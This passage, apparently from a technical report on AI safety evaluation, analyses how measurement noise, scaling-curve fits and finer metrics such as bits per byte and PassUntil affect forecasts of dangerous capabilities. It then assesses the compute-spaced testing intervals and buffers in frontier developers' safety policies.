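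The best check is to compare the models' distances from the curve with the spread between repeated runs of one size. In the third row, the distances imply an s of 2.5 points. If repeated runs differ by much less than that, the curve is probably wrong. Noise should put models above and below the curve at random, so a pattern in the errors also suggests that the curve is wrong. In the third row, the middle scores are above the curve and both ends are below it, but with only five models, such a pattern can easily arise by chance.

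Another check is to fit the curve without the largest of the small models and see whether it predicts that model's result. This can expose a curve that is wrong near the existing data, but it can't rule out a sudden rise at larger scales.

Adding more data also helps to separate the two kinds of error, because more runs reduce the effect of noise but do not correct a wrong formula. For example, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest model in the Delphi series, trained with 10²³ operations, scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A standard S-shaped curve fitted to models with up to 10²⁰ operations predicted a score about 13 points too low. Including models with up to 10²² operations, 100 times as much compute, reduced the error only to 12 points.

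Noise is unlikely to explain the 12-point deviation. The researchers averaged three seeds at every size below the largest and sampled 64 answers per question from each model. The largest model had only one run, but other researchers have measured seed and checkpoint variation of around 1 point on GSM8K, so noise would very rarely produce a deviation that large. Nearly all the smaller models scored close to zero, so their results contained almost no information about where the rise would begin or how steep it would be.

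van Adrichem and colleagues obtained that information by making the test easier. One of their methods shows the model a worked solution with some of its words hidden. With half the words hidden, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upwards scored above 7%, although without help scores stayed near the floor until 10²². Showing more of the solution raised scores in much the same way as adding compute. The researchers therefore fitted a single S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of the two,

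β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is the logarithm of compute and H is the amount of help. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test. With another kind of help, in which a stronger model influences the choice of each token, a curve fitted to models with up to 10²⁰ operations came within 3 points of the largest model's score.

Across several families of models and three tests, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. The method still assumes a curve. It also assumes that hints can substitute for compute at a constant rate, which fitted some combinations of models and tests better than others. It requires worked solutions or a stronger model, and the researchers have not yet tried it on the long, many-step tasks that matter most for dangerous capabilities.

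## Measures finer than pass or fail

When every small model scores zero on a test, a forecaster has no trend to extend. The forecaster can get around this by giving the models hints or by replacing the pass-or-fail mark with a measure of how close each model came to passing.

### What a pass-or-fail mark leaves out

Suppose one model completes a task in 1 of every 10,000 attempts and a later model in 1 of every 100. The later model succeeds a hundred times as often, but if each model gets ten attempts, both will probably score zero.

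Recording only whether a model passes or fails each task discards information about the quality of its work. If that quality varies along a bell curve, and the model passes when it exceeds a fixed threshold, the loss can be calculated. To estimate the model's average quality as precisely as 100 direct measurements of quality would, a tester who records only passes and failures needs about 160 tasks if the model passes half of them, 450 if it passes 5%, and 1,400 if it passes 1%. The loss is worst at low scores, where a test has to work to give early warning.

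### The probability of the correct answer

A tester can record the probability that a model gives to the correct option on a multiple-choice test, or the model's loss on a correct answer when the test requires a written one. Madaan and colleagues compared such graded scores with pass-or-fail scores for their ten training runs. They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the average score by its standard deviation across seeds. The ratio was higher for graded scores on every test for which they had both kinds, increasing from 6.8 to 124 on HumanEval and from 7.9 to 15 on GSM8K.

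This ratio exaggerates the benefit, because it is high for any score that hardly varies, including one that hardly responds to training. On the lettered version of MMLU, the ratio was 348, even though the models gave the correct option an average probability of 0.251, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. A fairer calculation subtracts the guessing level first, to compare what the models have learned with the noise. The last two columns of this table do that, assuming an untrained model would divide its probability equally among the options.

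| Test | Ratio, pass or fail | Ratio, probability | Above guessing, pass or fail | Above guessing, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 39 | 662 | 14 | 46 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 46 | 382 | 17 | 26 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 199 | 1,641 | 70 | 53 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 608 | 1,921 | 391 | 226 |
| MMLU, lettered (general knowledge) | 52 | 348 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

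Most of the advantage disappears. With just ten runs, COPA is the only result in the last two columns that is clearly more than chance.

The HumanEval figure has a different problem because the graded score there is a loss. A better model has a lower average loss and, if the spread stays the same, a lower ratio of average to spread. Better evidence is how steadily each score improved over the 21 checkpoints of a run, measured by a rank correlation that equals 1 if the score improves every time. On HumanEval, the correlation was 0.79 for the pass-or-fail score and 0.98 for the loss, so the loss follows training more closely. On GSM8K, the graded score followed training less closely, with a correlation of 0.30 compared with 0.74 for the pass-or-fail score.

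### Bits per byte

Heineman and colleagues tested a related measure on all 30 of their tests. For each question they took a correct answer and calculated

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the answer) / (length of the answer in bytes)

A byte is roughly one character of English text. If a model gives a 40-character answer a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, it scores 0.5 bits per byte, where lower is better. The measure works even for a model that would never write the answer itself, because the model still gives the answer some probability.

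Their signal-to-noise ratio is defined differently from Madaan and colleagues', so the two papers' ratios can't be compared. The signal is the largest score gap between any two of 25 models of the same size trained on different data, and the noise is the checkpoint noise within a run. They divide both by the average score, which roughly cancels out in the ratio. A high ratio therefore requires the score to differ between models, and a constant score would have a ratio of zero.

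The table gives this ratio for models with one billion parameters, and the error from using models of up to that size to forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's result. Errors are percentages of the true value.

| Test | Ratio, pass or fail | Ratio, bits per byte | Forecast error, pass or fail | Forecast error, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 38.6% | 5.9% |
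| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 6.6 | 44.8 | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 20.2 | 22.6 | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 7.6% | 27.8% |

If extra compute separated models the way different training data did, and checkpoint noise were the only limit, the improvement on GSM8K would cut the smallest detectable compute increase to about a sixth as many doublings. For example, a minimum of 64x (six doublings) would fall to 2x (one doubling).

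Bits per byte also helped with choosing training data. On 90% of the tests, measuring 150-million-parameter models in bits per byte instead of pass-or-fail scores gave better predictions of which of two datasets would produce the better billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, the predictions were right 46% of the time with pass-or-fail scores, no better than chance, and 77% of the time with bits per byte.

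Forecast errors fell on 73% of the tests. The exceptions include SQuAD, Jeopardy, PIQA and AutoBencher. On SQuAD the signal-to-noise ratio improved while the forecast became much worse, so noise is unlikely to be the cause. The fitted curve probably had the wrong shape.

### Whether the gain survives conversion

The bits-per-byte errors appear to show how far off the predictions of the large model's bits per byte were, not the predictions of how many questions it would pass. Heineman and colleagues forecast pass-or-fail scores in the usual two steps, first predicting the loss on the correct answers and then converting it into a score. The two columns of errors therefore roughly show the same kind of forecast before and after conversion. On MBPP, the error was 1.0% before conversion and 23.6% after.

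This comparison is approximate because the units differ and a small percentage error in bits per byte can correspond to a lot of compute. If each doubling of compute lowers bits per byte by a tenth, a 5.9% error is equivalent to more than half a doubling. Still, most of the precision on mathematics and programming seems to have been lost in the conversion from loss to score. The conversion can also hide an error, because near a perfect score a bad forecast of the loss barely changes the forecast of the score. This may have happened on SQuAD.

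### Success rates from very many attempts

A tester can avoid conversion by measuring the success rate directly, even when it is very small. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for this, PassUntil, in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. The model attempts a question until it has passed r times, and if this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The researchers set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after at most 100,000 attempts.

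They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used all but the largest to predict its success rates. The curve was

−ln(success rate) = c/N^α

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. Krajewski and colleagues later used the same form with compute in place of N. Hu and colleagues fitted it to each question separately, because easy questions improve early and hard ones late. Where a hard question had too few passes to fit, they estimated its success rate from the loss.

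| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 4.40% | 3% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.352% | 2% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films from emoji) | 0.26% | 0.31% | 19% |

These are good forecasts of very low success rates on two tests where a conventional score would have been close to zero. The 0.05% error must be partly luck, since one or two passes per question leave the actual rate uncertain by several percent of its value. The extrapolation was also short. Hu and colleagues trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest.

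The estimate r/K is also too high on average when r is small. If the true rate is 1%, stopping at the first pass gives an average estimate of 4.7%, and stopping at the second gives 1.9%. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes this bias, but requires at least two passes. The forecasts could still look accurate, because the same bias affected both the small models and the large one.

The main drawback is the number of attempts and tokens needed. For a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the first pass takes 10,000 attempts on average, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one pass takes about 30,000. Measuring the rate with a standard error of one fifth of its value takes 250,000. Detecting with 80% power that a second model is twice as reliable takes about 235,000 attempts by each model. If an answer is 300 tokens long, 10,000 attempts use 3 million tokens. AISI allows 100 million tokens for one attempt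 at a simulated network attack, so 10,000 of those attempts could use a trillion.

The method also needs an automatic checker and a task that a model can't pass by guessing. In 100,000 attempts, even unlikely guesses succeed, so Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It".

On three of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns, one or two of the smallest models never passed, even in 100,000 attempts. On the other five, success rates rose faster than the curve predicts, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. Hu and colleagues proved that if a task consists of several steps, each following the curve, success on the whole task improves more slowly than the curve predicts, because the hardest step eventually dominates. They suggest that the faster rise occurs when a model has several internal ways of solving a task and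 a better one takes over as the model grows. Their only evidence is that a formula based on this idea fits the data well.

Testers can also use repeated attempts to measure something other than the average success rate. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k, the share that it solves in all k. A model with a 1% chance of solving a task per attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If an attacker can retry freely and recognise success, pass@k is a better measure of the danger than the average success rate.

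### Credit for intermediate steps

For long tasks, a tester can divide the work into milestones and measure how often the model reaches each one when started from the one before. The product of these rates is an estimate of the model's chance of completing the whole task. Suppose a task has four milestones and the model has a 10% chance of reaching each, so that it completes the task in 1 of 10,000 attempts. With 900 attempts at each milestone, 3,600 in total, the tester can estimate this rate with a standard error of one fifth of its value. Running the whole task each time would take 250,000 attempts to reach the same precision.

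In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues checked this method on ten tasks that models could complete often enough for their success rate to be measured directly. They ran 100 attempts at each whole task and 100 at each milestone, mostly with GPT-4o. The directly measured rate was outside the method's 97.5% interval on only one task when success required submitting every intermediate result in the right order. When any correct final answer counted, as it would for a real user, the rate was outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated success. Models had found ways to complete the tasks that skipped or reordered the milestones.

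This error is in the worst direction for a test of dangerous capabilities, and more attempts would not correct it. The researchers had also chosen tasks whose steps depended on each other, which should have favoured the method.

A second method estimates the success rate by letting an expert help the model. At each step the model proposes several actions, ranked by probability, and the expert picks the first useful one. If that is the i-th action, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is one half even when the model's first choice is right, so a task with 20 trivial steps would get an estimated success rate of about one in a million. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were too low on every task and had little relationship to the actual success rates.

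*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model's failure on every milestone attempt implies about its chance of success if it can keep trying. The paper reanalyses a Google DeepMind test in which two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the model back to the start, these results are enough to conclude with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 185 milestone attempts. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, the same conclusion holds for only 10 attempts.

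The result depends on the assumption that a model's chance of passing a milestone during real use never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever happened earlier. The test cannot check this. In a counterexample from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a hidden factor decides whether every step in a campaign succeeds or every step fails, and it is favourable 10% of the time. Two milestones tested separately would each show a 10% success rate. Multiplying those rates gives 1%, but the true chance of completing both is 10%. Differences between training runs could have a similar effect. If only some runs produce models with an ability that all the milestones need, multiplying success rates averaged across runs would understate the danger from those models.

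### Choosing better questions

Another idea, borrowed from examinations for people, is to keep pass-or-fail marks but choose questions that carry more information. In item response theory, each question has a difficulty d and a discrimination a, which says how sharply it separates weak candidates from strong ones. In a common version, a candidate of ability θ passes with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

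Madaan and colleagues used a method of this kind to estimate each model's full-test score from the 100-question subsets on which they had scored their ten runs. The estimates were fairly accurate on average, but the method did not remove the extra noise that comes from using so few questions. On GSM8K, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 on the full test. When they compared 70 models in pairs, using the selected questions reversed the full-test order in up to 12% of cases, more often among the stronger models.

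Removing questions with low discrimination reduced the standard error slightly but shifted the scores. Questions that separated weaker models well often didn't separate the 14 strongest, partly because some questions that every weak model fails are informative only for strong ones. A developer who selects questions using existing models may therefore discard some that would be useful for evaluating the next model.

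### From a proxy to a hazardous task

The most precise measures are usually proxies for what a safety test needs to know, which is the chance that a model completes a hazardous task. If a tester fits a line that converts the proxy into this chance, the variance of the converted score is approximately

SE² = (g × SE of the proxy)² + (SE of the fitted line)² + τ²

Here g is how many points the task score changes per unit of the proxy, and τ is the typical distance between a model's true score and the line. A more precise proxy reduces only the first term.

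The value of τ matters most when comparing two models. If τ is 3 points and there is no other error, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 × √2 × 3, or about 12 points. At 5 points per doubling, this corresponds to a compute increase of about 5x. That is far smaller than the 77x needed with a 40-task test, but a fourfold increase would still be too small to detect reliably.

To fit the line, the tester needs models with known results on the hazardous tasks, so noise from the small test still affects the line. If ten models score near 50% on different sets of 40 tasks, each score has a standard error of 7.9 points, and the fitted line has a standard error of at least 2.5 points. If all existing models fail every task, the tester can't fit a line. The tester can get better data by using easier tasks instead of the hazardous ones, but then has to assume that the same conversion applies to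 both.

Another difficulty is that many long agent tasks have no reference answer. A model can break into a network by many routes, and its next step depends on how the network responds. The probability it assigns to one expert's record of an attack measures how closely it would imitate that expert. Even for short programs, the probability of a reference solution can differ greatly from the chance of success. At 0.5 bits per byte, a 200-character reference solution has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but the model may still pass most of the time by writing different programs. Partly for this reason, Hu and colleagues measured success by sampling, and found that questions with the same loss could have different success rates.

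## Assessments spaced by compute

A developer that tests its models each time compute grows by a fixed factor has to choose that factor. OpenAI first chose 2x, Anthropic 4x and Google DeepMind 6x. All three are among the twelve companies that had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

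### The intervals developers chose

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the warning level and the level of concern, larger than the fourfold testing interval, so that training could continue while staff ran the tests. For more dangerous models, it suggested that testing after every twofold increase might be appropriate.

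Anthropic stated the buffer as a multiple of compute but the warning threshold as a number of tasks passed. For autonomous abilities, it listed five placeholder tasks, such as adding a feature to a web framework, each of which should take a human expert 2 to 8 hours. A model passed a task by succeeding at least once in ten tries, and reached the threshold by passing at least half of the tasks. Anthropic chose 50% to create the buffer, but gave no calculation connecting that figure to a sixfold increase in compute.

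Passing at least half of the five tasks means passing three or more. If a model has the same chance p of succeeding in any attempt at any task, it passes each task within ten tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. The chance that it passes three or more tasks is 5% when p is 2%, 32% when p is 5%, 77% when p is 10% and 99% when p is 20%. Ten tries make sense for an early warning because a single try would usually miss a weak ability. Anthropic reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily, but such a model would stay below the threshold in almost a quarter of tests. This calculation leaves out the question noise from having only five tasks.

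OpenAI published its first policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. It sorts risks into four levels, from low to critical, and rules out further development of any model that is still critical after safeguards. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, quotes the company's promise to test its frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, also gives 2x as the longest interval between tests, and adds that OpenAI would fine-tune the models before testing to bring out dangerous capabilities.

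In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind (May 2024) set a wider interval, aiming to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Albergotti (2024) reported the same figures in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. The tests would flag any model that might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round, with an "adequate safety buffer". *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical forum post, interprets that buffer as at least 6x.

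### What became of the intervals

Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024. It kept the 4x interval but extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. In its public record of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that its most recent tests had finished three days late, and that staff had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer.

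Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer from its revised policy because it could not yet make confident predictions about buffers. Instead, staff had to estimate informally how further training would affect test results. Anthropic then had to argue that its model was far enough from each danger threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the compute interval. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models, their risks and its safeguards. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those already covered. Version 3.4, effective July 2026, keeps this approach and does not quantify how much more capable such a model must be.

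OpenAI issued the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes Capabilities Reports, formerly called scorecards, which assess whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in April 2026, is the latest of three further versions of that company's framework and still defines its thresholds by capability.

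Neither Anthropic's first policy nor version 3.4 discusses standard errors, confidence levels or differences between training runs. Anthropic warned in the first policy that nobody could yet establish a true upper limit on what a model can do, because testers might fail to bring out its full ability. Such a failure is a systematic error rather than noise.

Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the 2026 rewrite, so it would be wrong to conclude that noise ended the use of compute intervals. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But the 2024 admission about buffers concerns the same prediction that noise makes difficult.

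### The intervals compared with the noise

At the illustrative slope of 5 points per doubling, a 2x increase in compute adds 5 points to a test score, a 4x increase adds 10 and a 6x increase adds about 13. For models scoring near 50%, the table shows how often three tests would detect these gains at the usual 5% significance level.

| Test | Minimum detectable effect | 2x (5 points) | 4x (10 points) | 6x (13 points) |
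|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, unpaired | 31 points | 7% | 15% | 21% |
| 40 tasks, paired | 22 points | 10% | 24% | 37% |
| 1,000 questions, unpaired, seed standard deviation of 1 point | 7.4 points | 47% | 97% | over 99% |

Pairing raises the 40-task test's chance of detecting a fourfold increase from about one in seven to about one in four, which is still too low to rely on.

The slope of 5 points may be too high. The constants that Krajewski and colleagues fitted imply 3.7 points per doubling on ARC Challenge, so the three intervals would add 3.7, 7.4 and 9.6 points. The 1,000-question test would then detect these gains 29%, 80% and 95% of the time, and the paired 40-task test only 8%, 15% and 23% of the time. On LBPP, the harder programming test, a fourfold increase in compute would raise a score of 9% by only 4 or 5 points. An unpaired test with 40 such tasks would detect that gain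 at most about one time in ten.

A developer could choose the number of tasks in a test to suit the compute interval. With a slope of 5 points, paired results, one answer per task and a seed standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a gain with 80% power takes about 130 tasks for a 6x interval, 230 for 4x and 2,100 for 2x. The 2x interval needs so many because seed variance alone accounts for most of the error the test can tolerate. FrontierCyber, with 226 challenges, is roughly large enough for a 4x interval, but most of the hazardous-task tests that developers and outside testers have described are far smaller.

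These detection rates matter most to a developer who wants to use the gain from the last step to predict the gain from the next. A developer who only wants to know whether a model is close to a danger line doesn't need to prove that it is better than its predecessor. For example, a model that passes none of 40 tasks is very unlikely to be able to pass half of them.

Noise could also affect whether a full assessment took place. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic began with automated tests and had to go further only if a model showed at least a 4x gain in effective compute or six months had passed. Suppose a developer estimated this gain from scores on a paired test with 1,000 questions. The standard error of 1.6 points corresponds to 0.3 doublings, so a true 4x gain could measure as anything from about 2.6x to 6.1x, and would measure below 4x half the time. Anthropic planned to track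 effective compute during training on a weighted set of datasets in areas such as coding and science. If it used the loss on those datasets, the real error was probably much smaller.

### Converting a buffer into points

A compute buffer offers protection only once a developer converts it into a warning score. If the danger line is a score of 50% and scores rise 5 points with each doubling of compute, a 6x buffer is worth about 13 points, which puts the warning line at 37%.

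A buffer calculated from the wrong slope will be too small or too large. On a test with the GSM8K slope of 9.2 points per doubling, 13 points would correspond to only about a 2.6x increase in compute. This is less than the 4x interval, so a model just below the warning line could pass the danger line before the next test. With the ARC Challenge slope, the same 13 points would correspond to about an 11x increase, and the developer would stop much earlier than intended.

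Measuring the slope on the hazardous tasks themselves doesn't help much if there are only 40 of them. An unpaired comparison of two models two doublings apart gives a standard error of 5.6 points per doubling, which is larger than the slope. A trend fitted to several models is considerably more precise, but only if the developer has chosen the right shape of curve.

A 6x buffer with a 4x interval also leaves little room for measurement error. The next fourfold increase uses 10 of the 13 points, and the remaining 3 are less than half the standard error of a single 40-task score. Anthropic intended that margin to cover training that continued during the tests, so it was not really available for noise.

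For example, suppose a model's true ability is 42% when the developer tests it, already above the 37% warning line, and another fourfold increase in compute will take it to 52%. On 40 randomly chosen tasks, the model has a 23% chance of passing 14 or fewer. It would then score below the line, and the developer would continue training without knowing the model had crossed it. With 1,000 tasks, the chance of this error would be below 0.1%.

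### Sizing the buffer from an upper confidence bound

Comparing the danger line with the highest ability that is plausible given the results is safer than comparing it with the score. If the next increment of compute will add 10 points, training can continue safely only if the model's present ability is below 40%. The developer should therefore continue only if the test rules out an ability of 40% or more at the chosen confidence level.

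With 40 tasks and 95% confidence, this means the model must pass no more than 10. A model whose true ability was 40% would pass 10 or fewer only 3.5% of the time, but it would pass 11 or fewer 7% of the time. The alarm should therefore sound at 11 passes (27.5%), rather than at 15 as with the simple 6x buffer. With 1,000 questions, it should sound at about 37%, almost the same threshold as with the 6x buffer.

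The developer is also uncertain about the size of the next gain. If the forecast of the average gain has a standard error of 2 points, and each run varies by 1 point because of its seed, the buffer in points should be approximately

gain + 1.645 × √(SE² + 2² + 2 × 1²)

where SE is the standard error of the current model's score. The multiplier is 1.645 because only errors in one direction are dangerous. The table gives the resulting buffers, with their equivalents in compute at 5 points per doubling.

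| Interval | Expected gain | Buffer with 40 tasks | Buffer with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 points | 19 points (13x) | 10 points (3.9x) |
| 4x | 10 points | 24 points (26x) | 15 points (7.8x) |
| 6x | 13 points | 27 points (40x) | 18 points (12x) |

For a 4x interval, the buffer with 1,000 questions is slightly larger than the 6x in Anthropic's first policy. With 40 tasks, it is more than four times as large. Halving the interval to 2x has limited benefit because it reduces the expected gain by 5 points but not the measurement error.

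A large buffer also means more unnecessary pauses. A model with a true ability of 25% would reach only 35% after a fourfold increase in compute, well short of the danger line. But on a 40-task test with the alarm at 11 passes, it would set off the alarm 42% of the time. On a 1,000-question test with the alarm at 35%, it would practically never do so. A developer with a small test can therefore avoid most missed crossings only by accepting frequent false alarms.

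A developer can also set the next testing interval based on the latest result. Suppose a model passes 12 of 40 tasks. The 95% upper bound on its ability is 44%, which is 6 points below the danger line. If scores rise 5 points per doubling of compute, the next test should come by the time compute has grown 2.3x, or sooner if the slope is uncertain. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed something similar. If a model was just below a threshold, the official responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than 4x, but this limit was not tied to a confidence bound.

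### Repeated tests

A developer who tests more often has more chances to raise a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. OpenAI's first framework tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. The table shows what would happen if a developer ran one test per category at each interval while compute grew 64-fold.

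| Interval | Rounds of testing | Chance of a false alarm, one category | Chance of a false alarm, four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6 | 26% | 71% |
| 4x | 3 | 14% | 46% |
| 6x | 2 | 10% | 34% |

The developer could hold the chance of any false alarm in one category to 5% over six comparisons between successive models by raising the threshold for each comparison from 1.96 to 2.63 standard errors. For 40 unpaired tasks, that increases the minimum detectable effect from 31 to 39 points, even though each 2x step in compute adds only 5 points. Closer spacing therefore makes each step harder to detect, because the step is smaller and the threshold is higher.

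But closer spacing also gives a developer more chances to catch a dangerous model. In the earlier example, a model with a true ability of 42% had a 23% chance of scoring below the warning line on 40 tasks. If the developer tested again after compute doubled, when the model had reached 47%, the chance of another miss would be about 9%. With new tasks each time, the chance of missing it twice would be 2%. A single test of 80 tasks at the start would take the same effort but leave an 18% chance of a miss. The two smaller tests do better because the second one measures a stronger model.

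Most of this benefit requires new tasks, because question noise in a reused set carries over to the next test. Reusing tasks also makes false alarms less independent than the table assumes, so the overall false alarm rate would be somewhat lower.

What a developer does after an alarm also affects the error rates. Anthropic's first policy called for a thorough analysis of whether an alarm had been overly conservative, and for new tests if it had. Further investigation is reasonable because many alarms from a small test will be false. But if a developer retests only after alarms and pauses only if the second test also raises one, the chance of missing the model at 42% rises from 23% to about 41%. Also retesting models that narrowly avoid an alarm would make the procedure less one-sided.

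### Abilities that cross the buffer in one step

The buffer calculations assume that the next model will improve by roughly the average amount. This assumption fails for abilities that some training runs acquire and others don't. In the earlier two-cluster example, runs score either 5% or 65%, and a fourfold increase in compute raises the share of runs scoring 65% from 30% to 60%.

A score of 5% on the smaller run would be far below any of the warning lines calculated above. If the two runs are independent, the next run has a 60% chance of scoring 65%, well above a danger line of 50%. Neither measuring the 5% more precisely nor adding a buffer of 13 or 24 points would reduce that chance.

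Testing at every doubling of compute would probably reveal the ability sooner after it appeared, and a 60-point jump is easy to see even with 40 tasks. The extra tests would not give advance warning, because the score can jump from 5% to 65% between any two tests. To reduce the danger, the developer would need security measures in place before the test, or a finer metric that rises before the ability appears.

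How often this happens with dangerous abilities is unknown, because the clearest examples come from small models and simple tasks.

### The case for spacing by compute

Even when a test is noisy, developers have reason to schedule it by compute rather than at random times. They know a run's compute in advance, so they have a clear date by which to get testers and tasks ready. The schedule does not have to predict the result. If the test turns out to be too small, developers can use a larger test or a wider buffer and keep the same schedule.

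The average gain from compute is also more predictable than the gain in a single step, and regular tests provide the data to estimate it. Anthropic's first policy called for internal forecasts before each training run, and Anthropic later asked staff to estimate how a model would score on the same tasks at the next round of tests. If developers recorded such forecasts and compared them with the results, they could learn how large their errors usually are and set the buffer accordingly, though this would take more than a handful of forecasts.

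These arguments support using compute to schedule assessments. They give much less support to a fixed buffer such as 6x, because the developer can't tell how many points of protection it provides without knowing how fast scores on that test rise with compute. It would be more useful to state the buffer as a probability, such as a 5% chance that the next model crosses the danger line without warning, and calculate the score from that.

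Post-training improvements are another difficulty. Heim and Koessler estimate that in the best cases they can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, which is more than a 4x interval. Anthropic dealt with this by adding a time limit. It explained in version 2.2 that it measured the limit in calendar months because it had no metric for estimating the effect of these improvements more precisely.

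### The same noise under a calendar rule

Scheduling assessments by calendar time instead of compute does not remove the measurement problem. Anthropic's example of a year of baseline progress is a threefold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in efficiency, which together increase effective compute ninefold. At that rate, effective compute would grow 1.7x to 3x in the three to six months between Risk Reports. If scores rise 5 points per doubling, models would gain only 4 to 8 points in that time, compared with 10 points over a 4x interval.

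A company can now use many kinds of evidence to decide whether a model is "significantly more capable", and a judgment based on several large tests should be less noisy than one based on 40 tasks. But unless the company states how large a difference counts as significant, outsiders can't calculate how often it would miss such a difference.

One threshold in version 3.4 also depends directly on the rate of improvement. Anthropic would conclude that AI was dramatically accelerating AI research if, among other conditions, it observed or expected progress at twice the fastest rate that had been sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. In the ninefold example, effective compute would grow 81-fold in one year, and six months of progress would add about 16 points on the illustrative test instead of 8.

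Even if the developer knew the normal rate exactly, distinguishing a 16-point gain from an 8-point gain would be as hard as detecting an 8-point gain. A paired test with 40 tasks would detect the difference about 17% of the time, and the 1,000-question test about 85%. In practice, the normal rate is also uncertain, and three generations provide few data points for estimating it. Anthropic's July 2026 revision changed the definition of this threshold again, and the company acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to put into practice.
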